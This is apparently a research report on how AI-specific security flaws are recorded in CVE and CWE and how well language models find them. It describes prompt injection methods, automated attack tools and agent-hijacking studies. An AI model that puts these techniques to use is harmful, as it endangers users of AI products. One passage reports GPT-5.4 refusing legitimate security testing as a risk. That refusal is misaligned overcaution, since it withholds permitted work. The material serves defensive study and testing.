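Many LLM-based products run only on the vendor's servers. The CVE rules allow IDs for flaws in these products and provide a tag for them, "exclusively-hosted-service", but they give the vendor considerable discretion over whether to disclose. Under the rules, a CVE Numbering Authority should disclose a flaw and assign an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the authority or supplier needs to act or assess the risk. When a company repairs its own hosted assistant, customers usually have nothing to install. If the company also judges the potential harm to be minor, it can fix the flaw without telling anyone.

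OpenAI (2025) explains how it uses this discretion in its policy on vulnerabilities found in its products by people outside its normal internal security processes. It generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour, and OpenAI directs reports about them to separate channels.

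Amazon's Kiro Web, a hosted service, has a CVE record for a prompt injection flaw. If someone reported a similar flaw on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI would generally not assign it an ID. Refused reports rarely leave a public trace, so a tester could read about the flaw at Amazon and never hear of its equivalent at OpenAI.

Vendors also disagree about less serious flaws. The system-prompt leak in a monitoring product has a CVE record (CVE-2026-126767), but Piao and colleagues report that in 2023 four vendors formally excluded categories such as prompt extraction and off-topic chatbot answers.

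A finder who disagrees with a vendor's refusal has some recourse. Once a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to decide whether to assign an ID. If it declines or does not reply, a higher-level organisation in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another authority to assign an ID. If the flaw is still private, the finder has to contest the refusal through the programme's dispute process.

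This system largely excludes tools that a company builds only for its own staff. Authorities should not assign IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in a bank's internal document assistant, for example, would not normally enter the CVE list.

### Confidentiality and missing versions

OpenAI asks people who find flaws to keep the details private while it works on a repair, and then agrees a disclosure timeline with them. This common arrangement protects users and delays the public record without necessarily preventing it. A permanent confidentiality agreement can prevent the record altogether, because every CVE record must cite at least one public reference other than itself. Piao and colleagues also found ten companies with private bounty programmes, whose scope only invited researchers can see.

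In August 2026, the CVE Program addressed part of this problem by requiring each authority to offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. An authority that fails to do so loses its right to the first decision, and the finder can go to another authority. The rule helps a finder who has not yet agreed to secrecy, but it does not release anyone from an existing contract.

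A hosted assistant may also have no clear affected version, because the vendor can change its model, system prompt or tools at any time without changing the product's name. An authority can still create a record by identifying the product by dates instead of version numbers, and can mark the product's status as "unknown" while it investigates. But a date is much less useful to a tester than a version number. A tester can install an old version of open-source software and reproduce the flaw, while a hosted assistant's old combination of model and instructions may no longer exist outside the vendor.

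### How the weakness catalogue came to include AI

A CVE record must state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry. Since August 2026, an authority that cannot yet determine the type may leave it out temporarily. Authorities can therefore still create a record when CWE has no suitable AI entry, but the lack of one leads them to choose an older, more general type.

| Date | Change to the CWE catalogue |
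|---|---|
| July 2024 | CWE-1426: failure to validate the output of generative AI |
| November 2024 | CWE-1427: prompt injection (version 4.16) |
| September 2025 | CWE-1434: unsafe settings for generating a model's output |
| April 2026 | A collection of entries relevant to AI products (version 4.20) |
| October 2026 | Support for the stages of AI development (version 5.0) |

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry for prompt injection in June 2024, and MITRE published it five months later. By then, almost 22 months had passed since the first public report of the LangChain flaw. Nearly 17 of those months passed before Rattray submitted the entry, so MITRE's review explains only a small part of the delay.

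In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are general software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, such as path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. The other four are specific to AI: the three recent entries in the table and CWE-1039, an older entry for recognition systems that attackers can fool with altered images or sounds. Of these four labels, only CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 fit most flaws in which a language model processes hostile text.

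Version 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026, with 956 weaknesses and a new data format. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), an entry can now specify the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises, or at which developers can detect or reduce it. This could help testers tell a problem that begins in training from one that begins when a developer connects a model to a tool. Scanners that have not adopted the new format can use version 4.21, released in parallel, but it includes some of this information only as notes.

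### Attacks without a clear weakness

In a research note in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE acknowledges that even with the new entries, common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible. An attack is an adversary's action, while a weakness is the mistake that lets the attack succeed.

In SQL injection, the attack is clearly distinct from the weakness. The attack is a database command hidden in ordinary input, and the weakness is the program's failure to keep commands and data apart, which code reviewers can look for.

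A prompt injection attack is equally easy to describe, but several things could count as the mistake. In the LangChain math chain, for example, an analyst could blame the prompt template for failing to separate the user's question from the developer's instructions (CWE-1427), the chain for passing unchecked output to an interpreter (CWE-1426), or the interpreter for running with more rights than it needed (CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges). All three descriptions are reasonable, so two analysts could label the same flaw differently, and each label suggests a different repair.

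MITRE's guidance also leaves other boundaries between weakness types unclear. A jailbreak, like some indirect injections, may need a type other than CWE-1427, but the entry does not specify which one. MITRE lists three of the four AI-specific weaknesses again under general software weaknesses.

MITRE's staff think the CWE catalogue can accommodate AI without treating it as a complete exception. AI researchers often stress that models mix instructions with data. MITRE's staff point out that most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether the cause is the design, the code, the configuration or the data, so a tester can describe what the product did wrong without first settling why the model complied.

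### Records that NIST no longer completes

Since April 2026, NIST has marked every record outside its priority groups (exploited flaws, federal software and critical software) as lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate attention. It also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. That backlog began in early 2024, while the number of AI-related records was growing quickly.

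AI tools are not a priority group, but some may qualify as critical software. NIST's definition includes software with direct or privileged access to computing or network resources, and software that controls access to data. An agent that runs shell commands could fit the definition, but a small library that formats prompts might not, even if a flaw in it can expose many applications. Anyone can email NIST to request that it complete a particular record, and NIST will consider the request as its resources allow.

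In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) examined the 13,441 records published in the first two months of the new policy, excluding any later rejected. NIST had not scheduled 5,099 (38%) for enrichment and had analysed 6,759 (50%). Only 2,645 (20%) had a severity score from NIST, partly because NIST no longer routinely adds one when the numbering authority has already done so. Bos gives no separate figures for AI products. Small open-source AI tools may well fare worse than average, since federal agencies are less likely to use them.

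The change probably matters less for AI-specific weakness types than these figures suggest. NIST's analysts choose from a subset of the CWE catalogue called CWE-1003, and MITRE's page for prompt injection does not list CWE-1003 among the groups that entry belongs to. Even before April 2026, an analyst would probably have given a prompt injection flaw a more general type, such as command injection.

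An accurate AI label therefore depends mainly on the organisation that assigns the CVE ID. The CVE Program is trying to improve labelling by one new group, AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets them assign IDs to flaws they find in other organisations' products. They must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and fully specify the weakness type. But they may not assign an ID when the product's supplier is a numbering authority, so a company such as OpenAI still makes the first decision about flaws in its own products.

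### The case against numbering model behaviour

There are good reasons not to give every manipulable model a CVE ID. NVIDIA argues that IDs should go to frameworks and applications, not models. The CVE Program's working group on AI similarly emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. The group drafted a guide to when flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe model loading should receive IDs.

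The LangChain flaw supports this argument. The model did what its developers had trained it to do, and the danger came from the chain around it. If the record had named the model as the flawed product, the model's users would have looked for a patch that did not exist, and LangChain's users might have missed the warning. Switching to another model would probably not have made the chain safe.

The second objection is that attackers can phrase the same request in countless ways, so a separate ID for each successful prompt would soon overwhelm the catalogue. Participants at the July 2026 forum said the workload of processing reports was already hard to sustain, and complained of duplicates, false positives and fabricated findings in AI-generated reports.

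However, the CVE rules already prevent most of this growth. An authority should assign separate IDs only to flaws that developers can fix independently. If one fix would stop a thousand different prompts, they all exploit the same flaw and need only one ID. A single ID also covers all the products that are vulnerable because they rely on a function nobody can use securely. For LLMs, this might mean one record for models' general susceptibility to prompt injection, from which testers would learn very little about any particular product.

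Under the rules, an authority should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available, which also weakens the argument that flaws without a fix do not belong in the catalogue. If the authority cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning an ID so that people can identify and discuss the issue.

NVIDIA's argument is persuasive for jailbreaks that only produce offensive text and for weaknesses that all language models share. It does not justify leaving out a prompt injection that lets an attacker read private data or run code through a particular product, because the developer can repair that product's flaw even if the underlying model remains easy to manipulate.

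### Reporting schemes built for AI

Some companies handle excluded findings through separate channels. Google has a dedicated reward programme for abuse risks, OpenAI takes reports on model safety separately, and Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that direct AI issues to an alternative contact. These channels can get a report to the right team, but outsiders learn from it only if the company publishes the details.

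The AI Incident Database is public and much broader. In December 2024 it had 1,130 entries from journalists, researchers and ordinary users. Its reviewers label each entry by type of harm, such as discrimination or misinformation, and most of the incidents concern unsafe content. The database is useful for deciding which harms to test for. It is less useful for learning how to find a security flaw, because a report need not include the input that caused the harm, the affected version or the code that needs repair. It also records events that have already happened, whereas a CVE record can warn people before anyone exploits the flaw.

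The bounty platform huntr comes closer to what testers need, since its reports describe specific flaws in specific AI packages. But most recorded flaws in AI packages are conventional, so even hundreds of reports on such a platform can include few examples of AI-specific flaws.

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposes adding new standards for AI vulnerabilities to trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program rather than building a separate system. It also supports the creation of the AI-ISAC, a US centre for sharing information about AI security. Shared standards could make AI flaws easier to find in the databases that testers and scanners already use. The centre would help its members, but if it shared its findings only with them, those findings would not reach independent testers or the public text that language models learn from.

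## Training material: what security datasets contain and leave out

Researchers choose which CVE records to turn into labelled examples. Many of the best-known datasets favour C and C++ programs or flaws that make a program crash, but few LLM-based products are written in those languages or have flaws of that kind.

### What the main datasets hold

Detection datasets test whether a model can recognise a flaw, and repair benchmarks test whether it can write a working fix. Researchers also use both as training data. In the table below, the sizes for PrimeVul and SVEN come from *VulAgent* (2025) and those for ReposVul from *LLMxCPG* (2025). *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LiveCVEBench and is also the source for PatchEval's languages. The remaining sizes and periods come from Ma and colleagues. The last column is a judgement based on the languages, dates and flaw types.

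| Dataset | Languages | Period | Contents | Room for AI-specific flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | C, C++ | Released March 2024 | 6,968 vulnerable functions, 140 types | Very little |
| SVEN | C, C++, Python | Released 2023 | 803 vulnerable and repaired pairs, 9 types | Very little |
| ReposVul | C, C++, Java, Python | Released 2024 | 6,134 CVE records, 236 types | A few Python cases at most |
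| ARVO | C, C++ | 2016–2024 | 5,001 flaws | Almost none |
| SEC-bench | C, C++ | 2016–2024 | 200 flaws, 17 types | Almost none |
| Vul4J | Java | 2012–2021 | 79 flaws, 25 types | Almost none |
| PatchEval | Python, JavaScript, Go | 2015–2025 | 1,000 flaws, 65 types | Some, number unknown |
| LiveCVEBench | 14 languages | May–December 2025 | 190 tasks, 74 types | Some |

PrimeVul, ARVO and SEC-bench cover only C and C++, so they leave out most of the code in LangChain, Langroid and vLLM, which are mainly Python projects. ARVO and SEC-bench also consist mostly of memory errors, which a checking tool can catch when the program crashes. A prompt injection normally doesn't cause a crash, so this kind of check would usually miss it.

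PrimeVul does include AI software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 pairs of functions from PrimeVul's test data, and 38 of them (20%) come from TensorFlow, more than from any other project. The selection contains only structural defects, such as writing past the end of a buffer, so all 38 pairs involve conventional software flaws. A model could learn about TensorFlow's memory errors from them, but not about prompt injection.

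*SecCodePRM* (2026) lists no AI-specific weakness types among those it gives for the SVEN, PrimeVul and ReposVul datasets. PrimeVul could not have used the labels for prompt injection or unvalidated model output, because MITRE added both after the dataset was released. A flaw involving an LLM could still appear under an older label such as code injection, which is listed for both PrimeVul and ReposVul.

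The datasets also share sources. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes building PrimeVul by merging BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, then removing duplicates. SVEN draws on two of the same collections. Gaps in the older collections therefore carry over into the newer ones, and adding up the table's rows would count some flaws more than once.

PatchEval and LiveCVEBench could include the most AI-specific flaws because they cover recent years and suitable programming languages. Luo and colleagues noticed that exploits of AI tools such as LangChain appeared often in the CVE list but were absent from existing benchmarks. LiveCVEBench has 19 AI-related tasks, about 10% of its total, but these probably include conventional flaws in tools such as PyTorch. Ma and colleagues found that 35% of LLM-related records described flaws that needed a model. If the same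 share applied to the 19 tasks, LiveCVEBench would contain six or seven LLM-in-the-loop flaws.

Luo and colleagues designed their benchmark to follow new threats, but they favoured records with a public exploit or patch and penalised those that required proprietary software or special hardware. These criteria make sense for a benchmark that has to reproduce each flaw, but they exclude most hosted assistants.

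The storage format also loses information. A dataset of function pairs can show that a program passes a string to an interpreter, but not the system prompt, the planted document, the model that read it or the number of attempts the attack needed. A learner could see the LangChain repair in such a dataset without learning that a model wrote the dangerous code.

Research on AI-assisted security testing has a similar gap. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) maps 21 studies from 2024 to mid-2026. Only one tests for flaws that LLM-based agents introduce, and most rely on benchmarks or open-source repositories for evaluation.

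### The chance of drawing no examples

At Maugeri's rate of 0.52% for adversarial-AI records, a random sample of n records would contain 0.0052 × n such records on average, and the probability that it contains none would be (1 − 0.0052)^n.

At a rate of about 0.52%, a random set of 1,000 records would contain about five adversarial-AI cases. A test set of 200 records would have a 35% chance of containing none, since 0.9948^200 is about 0.35. A researcher would need about 575 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

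One case is too few to measure a detector's success rate. Even with five, each case changes the result by 20 percentage points. A researcher who wanted 30 cases would have to draw nearly 5,800 records.

These estimates depend on a rate that may be too high. If half of Maugeri's adversarial records are classification errors, the chance that a 200-record set contains no adversarial records rises to 59%. Real datasets are also not random samples. SEC-bench has 200 flaws, but it focuses on C and C++ memory errors, so it is much less likely than a random set to include a prompt injection. A good overall score on such a benchmark provides no information about performance on AI-specific flaws.

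### What outsiders know about training corpora

Frontier labs do not publish their models' training data, so outsiders cannot count the AI-specific flaws in it. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, points out that OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". The claim that these datasets contain few AI-specific flaws is therefore an inference from the public record.

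Labs can also create training material that they never publish. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. According to *PISmith* (2026), a paper on a similar attack tool, GPT-Red earns a reward for each successful prompt injection, while the defending models earn one for resisting the injection and finishing their original task. OpenAI used the system in the post-training of GPT-5.6. A frontier model may therefore have been trained on many more prompt injections than the public databases contain.

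Developers of smaller security models disclose more about their training data. The model in *LLMxCPG*, for example, was trained partly on FormAI-v2, whose 5,893 vulnerable training samples cover just four types of flaw, all errors in memory handling or integer arithmetic. The model's PrimeVul training data covers eight types, with 518 samples of the most common but only one or two each of stack-based and heap-based buffer overflow, which researchers have known about for decades.

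There seems to be no public audit that counts AI-specific flaws in a security model's training corpus. The closest comparison is *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes how the Russian company Yandex audited the corpus for a general-purpose model in its Alice AI family. Yandex searched the web for pages that answered benchmark questions, confirmed that training on these pages raised scores, and then checked whether the corpus already contained them. Only 35% of the pages were in the corpus. Filters had discarded another 24%, and the remaining 41% had never entered the raw collection.

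In the Alice AI audit, a small classifier had rejected documents that a larger one ranked highly, and restoring them produced the most consistent improvement in scores. Filters could also reject security write-ups, because a page full of code fragments and attack strings may resemble poor-quality text. Nobody appears to have measured this, but the audit shows that useful public pages can be missing from a corpus.

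Secrecy about training data also makes test results harder to trust. If a model has seen the test flaws and their fixes, its score will overstate its ability. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of a test set to a model's fine-tuning data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. They also reviewed all 72 LLM security papers from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found at least one methodological pitfall in every paper.

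### Why rarity should matter

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant training documents. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

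Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators, who could read the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that once had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves had raised accuracy.

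Adding another large web corpus may not help. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora and found that the number of relevant documents per question was highly correlated between them (0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

Later research suggests how this happens. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes inserting fictional facts during training. Each exposure slightly strengthened the model's knowledge of a fact, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that learning jumps abruptly as the mix of data changes, once information passes a threshold frequency that depends on the model's size. A rare type of flaw could therefore appear in the corpus too seldom for the model to learn it.

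Diluting the useful material also seems to make training less effective. When the Alice AI developers mixed their factual documents into a much larger corpus, long training runs did not bring the gains they expected. They blamed the lower relative frequency of each fact, and further passes over the data did not solve the problem. Varied rewrites did help, and on an early Wikipedia-based test, training on the original texts together with rewrites and questions scored 6.9 percentage points higher than repeating the originals.

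*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that small models that saw one statement repeatedly often gave approximately correct answers, but those that saw varied examples were better at applying the fact. Several databases may carry copies of the same CVE description, so a model may learn less about a flaw than the number of pages about it suggests.

The argument from rarity is weaker for the newest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the name or date it had to supply. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of the facts, and they did much worse on rare facts than on popular ones.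 Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

A frontier model may have learned about a type of flaw but fail to recall it during a test. A checklist or a well-chosen question could be enough to prompt the model to recall it. But developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and the model may retain an obscure advisory much less well.

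Finding a flaw also takes more than recalling a fact. A model can notice that a program sends model output to an interpreter without remembering CVE-2023-29374. *QuiLL* (2025) found that older open models mostly detected the same familiar CVEs and missed the same other ones. It attributes this to models struggling with rare or complex cases, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. Research on rare facts makes it plausible that scarce examples hold testers back, but does not show by how much.

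### Frameworks that appear after the knowledge cutoff

A model may have no training examples of technologies or flaws that emerged after its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of 30 September 2024, and *Bulkhead* (2026), a study of flaws in software containers, still used it in experiments published in July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and MITRE's entry for prompt injection both date from November 2024, so GPT-5.1 could have learned little or nothing about either from its original training. Without the documentation or source code, its output can only be a guess about which functions in an MCP library run a command and which of their arguments a model fills in.

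Luo and colleagues found that nearly all of the ten models they tested repaired fewer flaws when the CVE record appeared after the model's release. Recordings of the agents at work suggest that they were more familiar with the older software and found the right place in the code sooner. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 10.3 on average for the newer flaws and step 6.4 for the older ones. On one newer flaw, GPT-5.1-Codex spent 34 steps exploring and then ran out of time.

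By contrast, *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that the training cutoff had no clear effect on agents' attempts to reproduce 100 Linux kernel flaws, 58 fixed before the cutoff and 42 after. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which also studied the kernel, found that Gemini 3 Pro's patches were more often almost identical to the official fix when that fix predated the cutoff, which suggests that the model may remember some fixes.

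The kernel may be a special case because it is more than 30 years old. Even when a kernel flaw is new, the related code, conventions and discussions appear many times in a model's training data, whereas a new LLM framework may be entirely unfamiliar. None of these experiments tests new LLM frameworks separately, so the size of the effect for them is unknown. Even a model's training cutoff can be uncertain. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) could only assume that its models' cutoffs fell in the first half of 2025.

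### Missing records of how testers work

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, argue that the main shortage concerns the process of testing. A published report usually describes the attack that worked and leaves out how the tester found it. They name four kinds of missing data:

- **Complete request traces.** These would contain every request to an application and every response, in order.
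- **Failed attempts.** A report may give the successful input without the 15 that failed before it. Dahiya and colleagues put the usual ratio at 49 failures for each success but do not explain where the figure comes from.
- **Multi-step chains.** Write-ups show the final sequence of steps, but not how the tester discovered it while moving between accounts and application states.
- **Business context.** The same flaw can be more serious at a bank than on a dating site, and no dataset records such differences.

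They attribute the gap to disclosure customs, confidentiality agreements and competition between companies. They also think that models trained without enough harmless examples learn to report too many flaws.

Dahiya and colleagues tested models on five web applications with 118 known flaws. The applications included a shop, a bank and a project-management service. The flaws were conventional, such as SQL injection, access to another customer's records and transfers of negative amounts. They tried four approaches, using Claude Code as the agent in the main comparison:

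| Approach | What the agent had | Flaws found | Share of 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | File access, a command line and web requests | 17 | 14% |
| Added tools | Also browser automation and Burp Suite, a web-testing program | 36 | 31% |
| Encoded procedures | The same added tools and a procedure for each type of flaw | 83 | 70% |
| Fixed procedures with programmed checks | No added tools; ordinary code confirmed each finding | 68 | 58% |

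These totals come from the paper's detailed results and do not match its abstract, which gives 4–8% for direct prompting and 10–19% with added tools. The top of each range matches the results for the first two applications alone, where the agent found 4 of 53 flaws with direct prompting and 10 with added tools. The abstract may describe an earlier version of the experiment.

The procedures describe what an experienced tester would do. To check whether one customer can read another's data, the agent logs in as both, lists the relevant addresses from the application's specification and requests the first customer's records from the second account. It reports a flaw only if the response contains the first customer's data, a normal response does not, and the page is more than an empty template. Without such instructions, agents tested addresses haphazardly, lost track of logins and reported "potential"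 flaws without comparing the responses.

Adding procedures raised the number of flaws found from 36 to 83 without retraining the model. The choice of model still mattered. With the same procedures, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of the 118 flaws and reported 45 false positives, and in longer runs it began repeating tests or running random ones. GPT-5.4 could not complete the procedures because it kept refusing the work as a security risk.

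SuperIntel employees wrote the paper, which concludes that the field needs specialised security models, a product the company sells. They also built the test applications and wrote the procedures, so the procedures may suit these flaws unusually well. The company also trains its models on these applications, which makes those models' results on them less convincing. In the fourth approach, replacing Claude with SuperIntel's models produced similar numbers of confirmed flaws.

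In a separate test, models judged whether individual functions in C, Java and Python were vulnerable. SuperIntel's defensive model classified 87.3% of the 150 samples correctly and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe ones. Codex 5.3, the best general model, classified 83.3% correctly, a difference of six samples, and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. The others flagged between 28% and 46% of the safe samples. Dahiya and colleagues do not report a score for the 80-billion-parameter open model on which they based their own, so the effect of their training is unclear.

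To fill the data gap, the paper proposes letting agents test deliberately vulnerable applications and recording about 1,000 test cases per application. Other models and fixed rules would then check the recordings before training. The paper's printed example is CVE-2023-51449, a path traversal flaw in Gradio, a library for building AI demonstrations. Although Gradio is AI software, the flaw is a conventional one. The paper does not test how much each of the four kinds of missing data would improve a model.

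Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that recordings of the process are useful. Training Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 4,000 recordings of Claude Opus 4.5 repairing flaws raised its score on LiveCVEBench from 5.3% to 35.8%. Training it on the same number of recordings of general command-line work raised the score to 21.7%, so more than half of the gain could come from better working habits. The model trained on repairs took almost four times as many steps and tested its repairs. After training on about 3,000 recordings in Python, JavaScript and Go, it also repaired more flaws in PHP and C, so a model may not need examples of every kind of software.

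Labelled examples helped much less in *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), which fine-tuned models on vulnerability data and tested them on 834 Linux kernel samples. Training changed how readily the models called code vulnerable, but the best score was 52.1%, barely above chance. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Bulkhead* supports the case for procedures with a set of 25 container flaws disclosed after GPT-5.1's training cutoff. Its structured method found 23 of them with GPT-5.1, while Codex, a general coding agent, found 13 with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. The method had the advantage of being specific to this kind of flaw, but the older model still did better with a good procedure than the newer one did without it.

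### Many attacks, few techniques

Attack prompts are plentiful. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants in one competition made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. Documented product flaws are far rarer. An attack prompt may show how to make a model violate its instructions, but a good vulnerability record also shows where the hostile text entered, what the product did with the model's output, which permissions made this harmful, and how the developer fixed the flaw.

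Even a large collection of attacks may contain little variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, Zhejiang University in China and the University of Waterloo in Canada. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

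The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one of the collections, and tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

The study compared two trained copies of the model, so it does not show that training made the model weaker than before. The researchers chose 40 test tasks that simple attacks could break on the unprotected model. The results therefore amount to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The gap of eight could partly be chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the study's four setups.

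The researchers think repetition explains at least part of the gap. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reuse the trick in new words. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

*AutoPI* (2026) shows that the number of successful attacks can be a poor measure of their variety. The paper sorts successful attacks into 34 techniques. A basic version of its tool covered 26 techniques with 230 successes, while no rival tool covered more than 22, even with up to 788 successes.

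PIPETTE, a system built by the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers, gives the attack tool an extra reward for new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, and the protected Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Because PIPETTE changes both the attack data and the agent's training, these results do not show how much of the improvement came from variety in the attacks alone.

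## Experiments: how well models find and fix AI-specific flaws

If a shortage of training examples holds models back, they should do worse on AI-specific flaws than on equally difficult conventional ones. Researchers have had models attack practice AI systems, list a target's weaknesses, and repair flaws that someone else had found. Repair should be assessed separately, because a model may be able to fix a well-described flaw that it could not have found itself.

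### Attacks on practice AI systems

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 70 practice challenges from Dreadnode, the security company where the researchers work. Each challenge is a small running system that hides a flag, a secret string that proves an attack worked. The model receives a description of the goal and some starter code, then writes Python to interact with the system. It cannot see the system's source code. Most models had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

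Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 and GPT-4.5 solved 34. Twenty-four of the challenges were not solved by any model. The last column of the table below is a simple average of the six best models' success rates.

| Type of challenge | Number | Rated easy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six best models |
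|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20 | 16 | 62% | 49% |
| Prompt injection through retrieved documents | 5 | 3 | 60% | 44% |
| Revealing a system prompt | 3 | 3 | 0% | 1% |
| Evasion (images, audio, other data) | 12 | 2 | 40% | 27% |
| Data analysis | 14 | 7 | 34% | 22% |
| Model inversion | 5 | 1 | 32% | 11% |
| System exploitation | 5 | 1 | 26% | 7% |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 83% | 67% |

The models were much better at prompt injection than at model inversion or system exploitation (attacks on the software and tools around a model). According to the abstract, even the best performers scored below 26% on the latter two types, but in the detailed results Claude scored 32% on inversion and 26% on exploitation.

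Difficulty explains part of this contrast. Dreadnode rates 16 of the 20 prompt injection challenges as easy, but only two of the ten inversion and exploitation challenges. Only 12 of these 30 challenges are rated medium or hard. On those, Claude succeeded in 40% of its attempts at prompt injection and 25% of its attempts at the other two types.

The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that models do worst where vulnerability records are scarcest. Prompt injection has few CVE records, while one of the system exploitation challenges involves malicious Python pickle files, which exploit unsafe deserialisation, a flaw with a long public history. But the web has many example prompts that trick chatbots, so the models may have learned prompt injection from those.

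Almost all of the 70 challenges are publicly available, so the models may also have seen solutions to them, which would inflate their scores. Even so, none of the models solved Librarian, though four of the 17 people who tried it did. In this challenge, a language model helps people query a library's database, and the attacker has to reach a hidden table. It resembles flaws in which a product runs a query that a model wrote.

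Some failures had little to do with security knowledge. To run code, a model had to place it between the correct pair of tags. Qwen 32B made syntax errors in 99.6% of its runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 80.7%, compared with 2.9% for o3-mini. The challenge servers also limited how often a model could send requests, which affected 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts.

### Newer agents as testers

The models tested in AIRTBench are now well behind the frontier. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, by having them search for weaknesses in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each coding agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

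Before writing an attack, the tester must state why the attack should work and what result would disprove that explanation. The tester then runs the attack in an isolated environment and compares the outcome with the explanation. An explanation enters the final collection only if it has at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, and enough of its tests support it.

The testers collected 117 of these explanations. The researchers then tried them on tasks the testers had not seen, with one attack per task. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. The rivals used a different model, Qwen-3.7-Max, to write attacks during the search, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

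Success depended heavily on the attacker's position. The success rate averaged about 76% on a benchmark where the attacker was the user and could give instructions over several turns, but was about 23% on one where the attacker could only plant text in content the agent read.

Frontier models can therefore find behavioural weaknesses in real AI products without a large database of earlier product flaws. For indirect attacks, however, all the methods received sample attacks from a public competition. The benchmarks' own published attacks also succeeded about 37% of the time, and did as well as the newly discovered ones on one of the three benchmarks.

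*Claudini* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks on models themselves. Frontier agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published methods, but the agents' algorithms require access to the target model's internals.

### Weaknesses with no CVE ID

A model might also struggle with uncatalogued flaws, whether or not they involve AI. For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable web environments around conventional software such as Jenkins and Apache Struts. They tested nine models, all now well over a year old.

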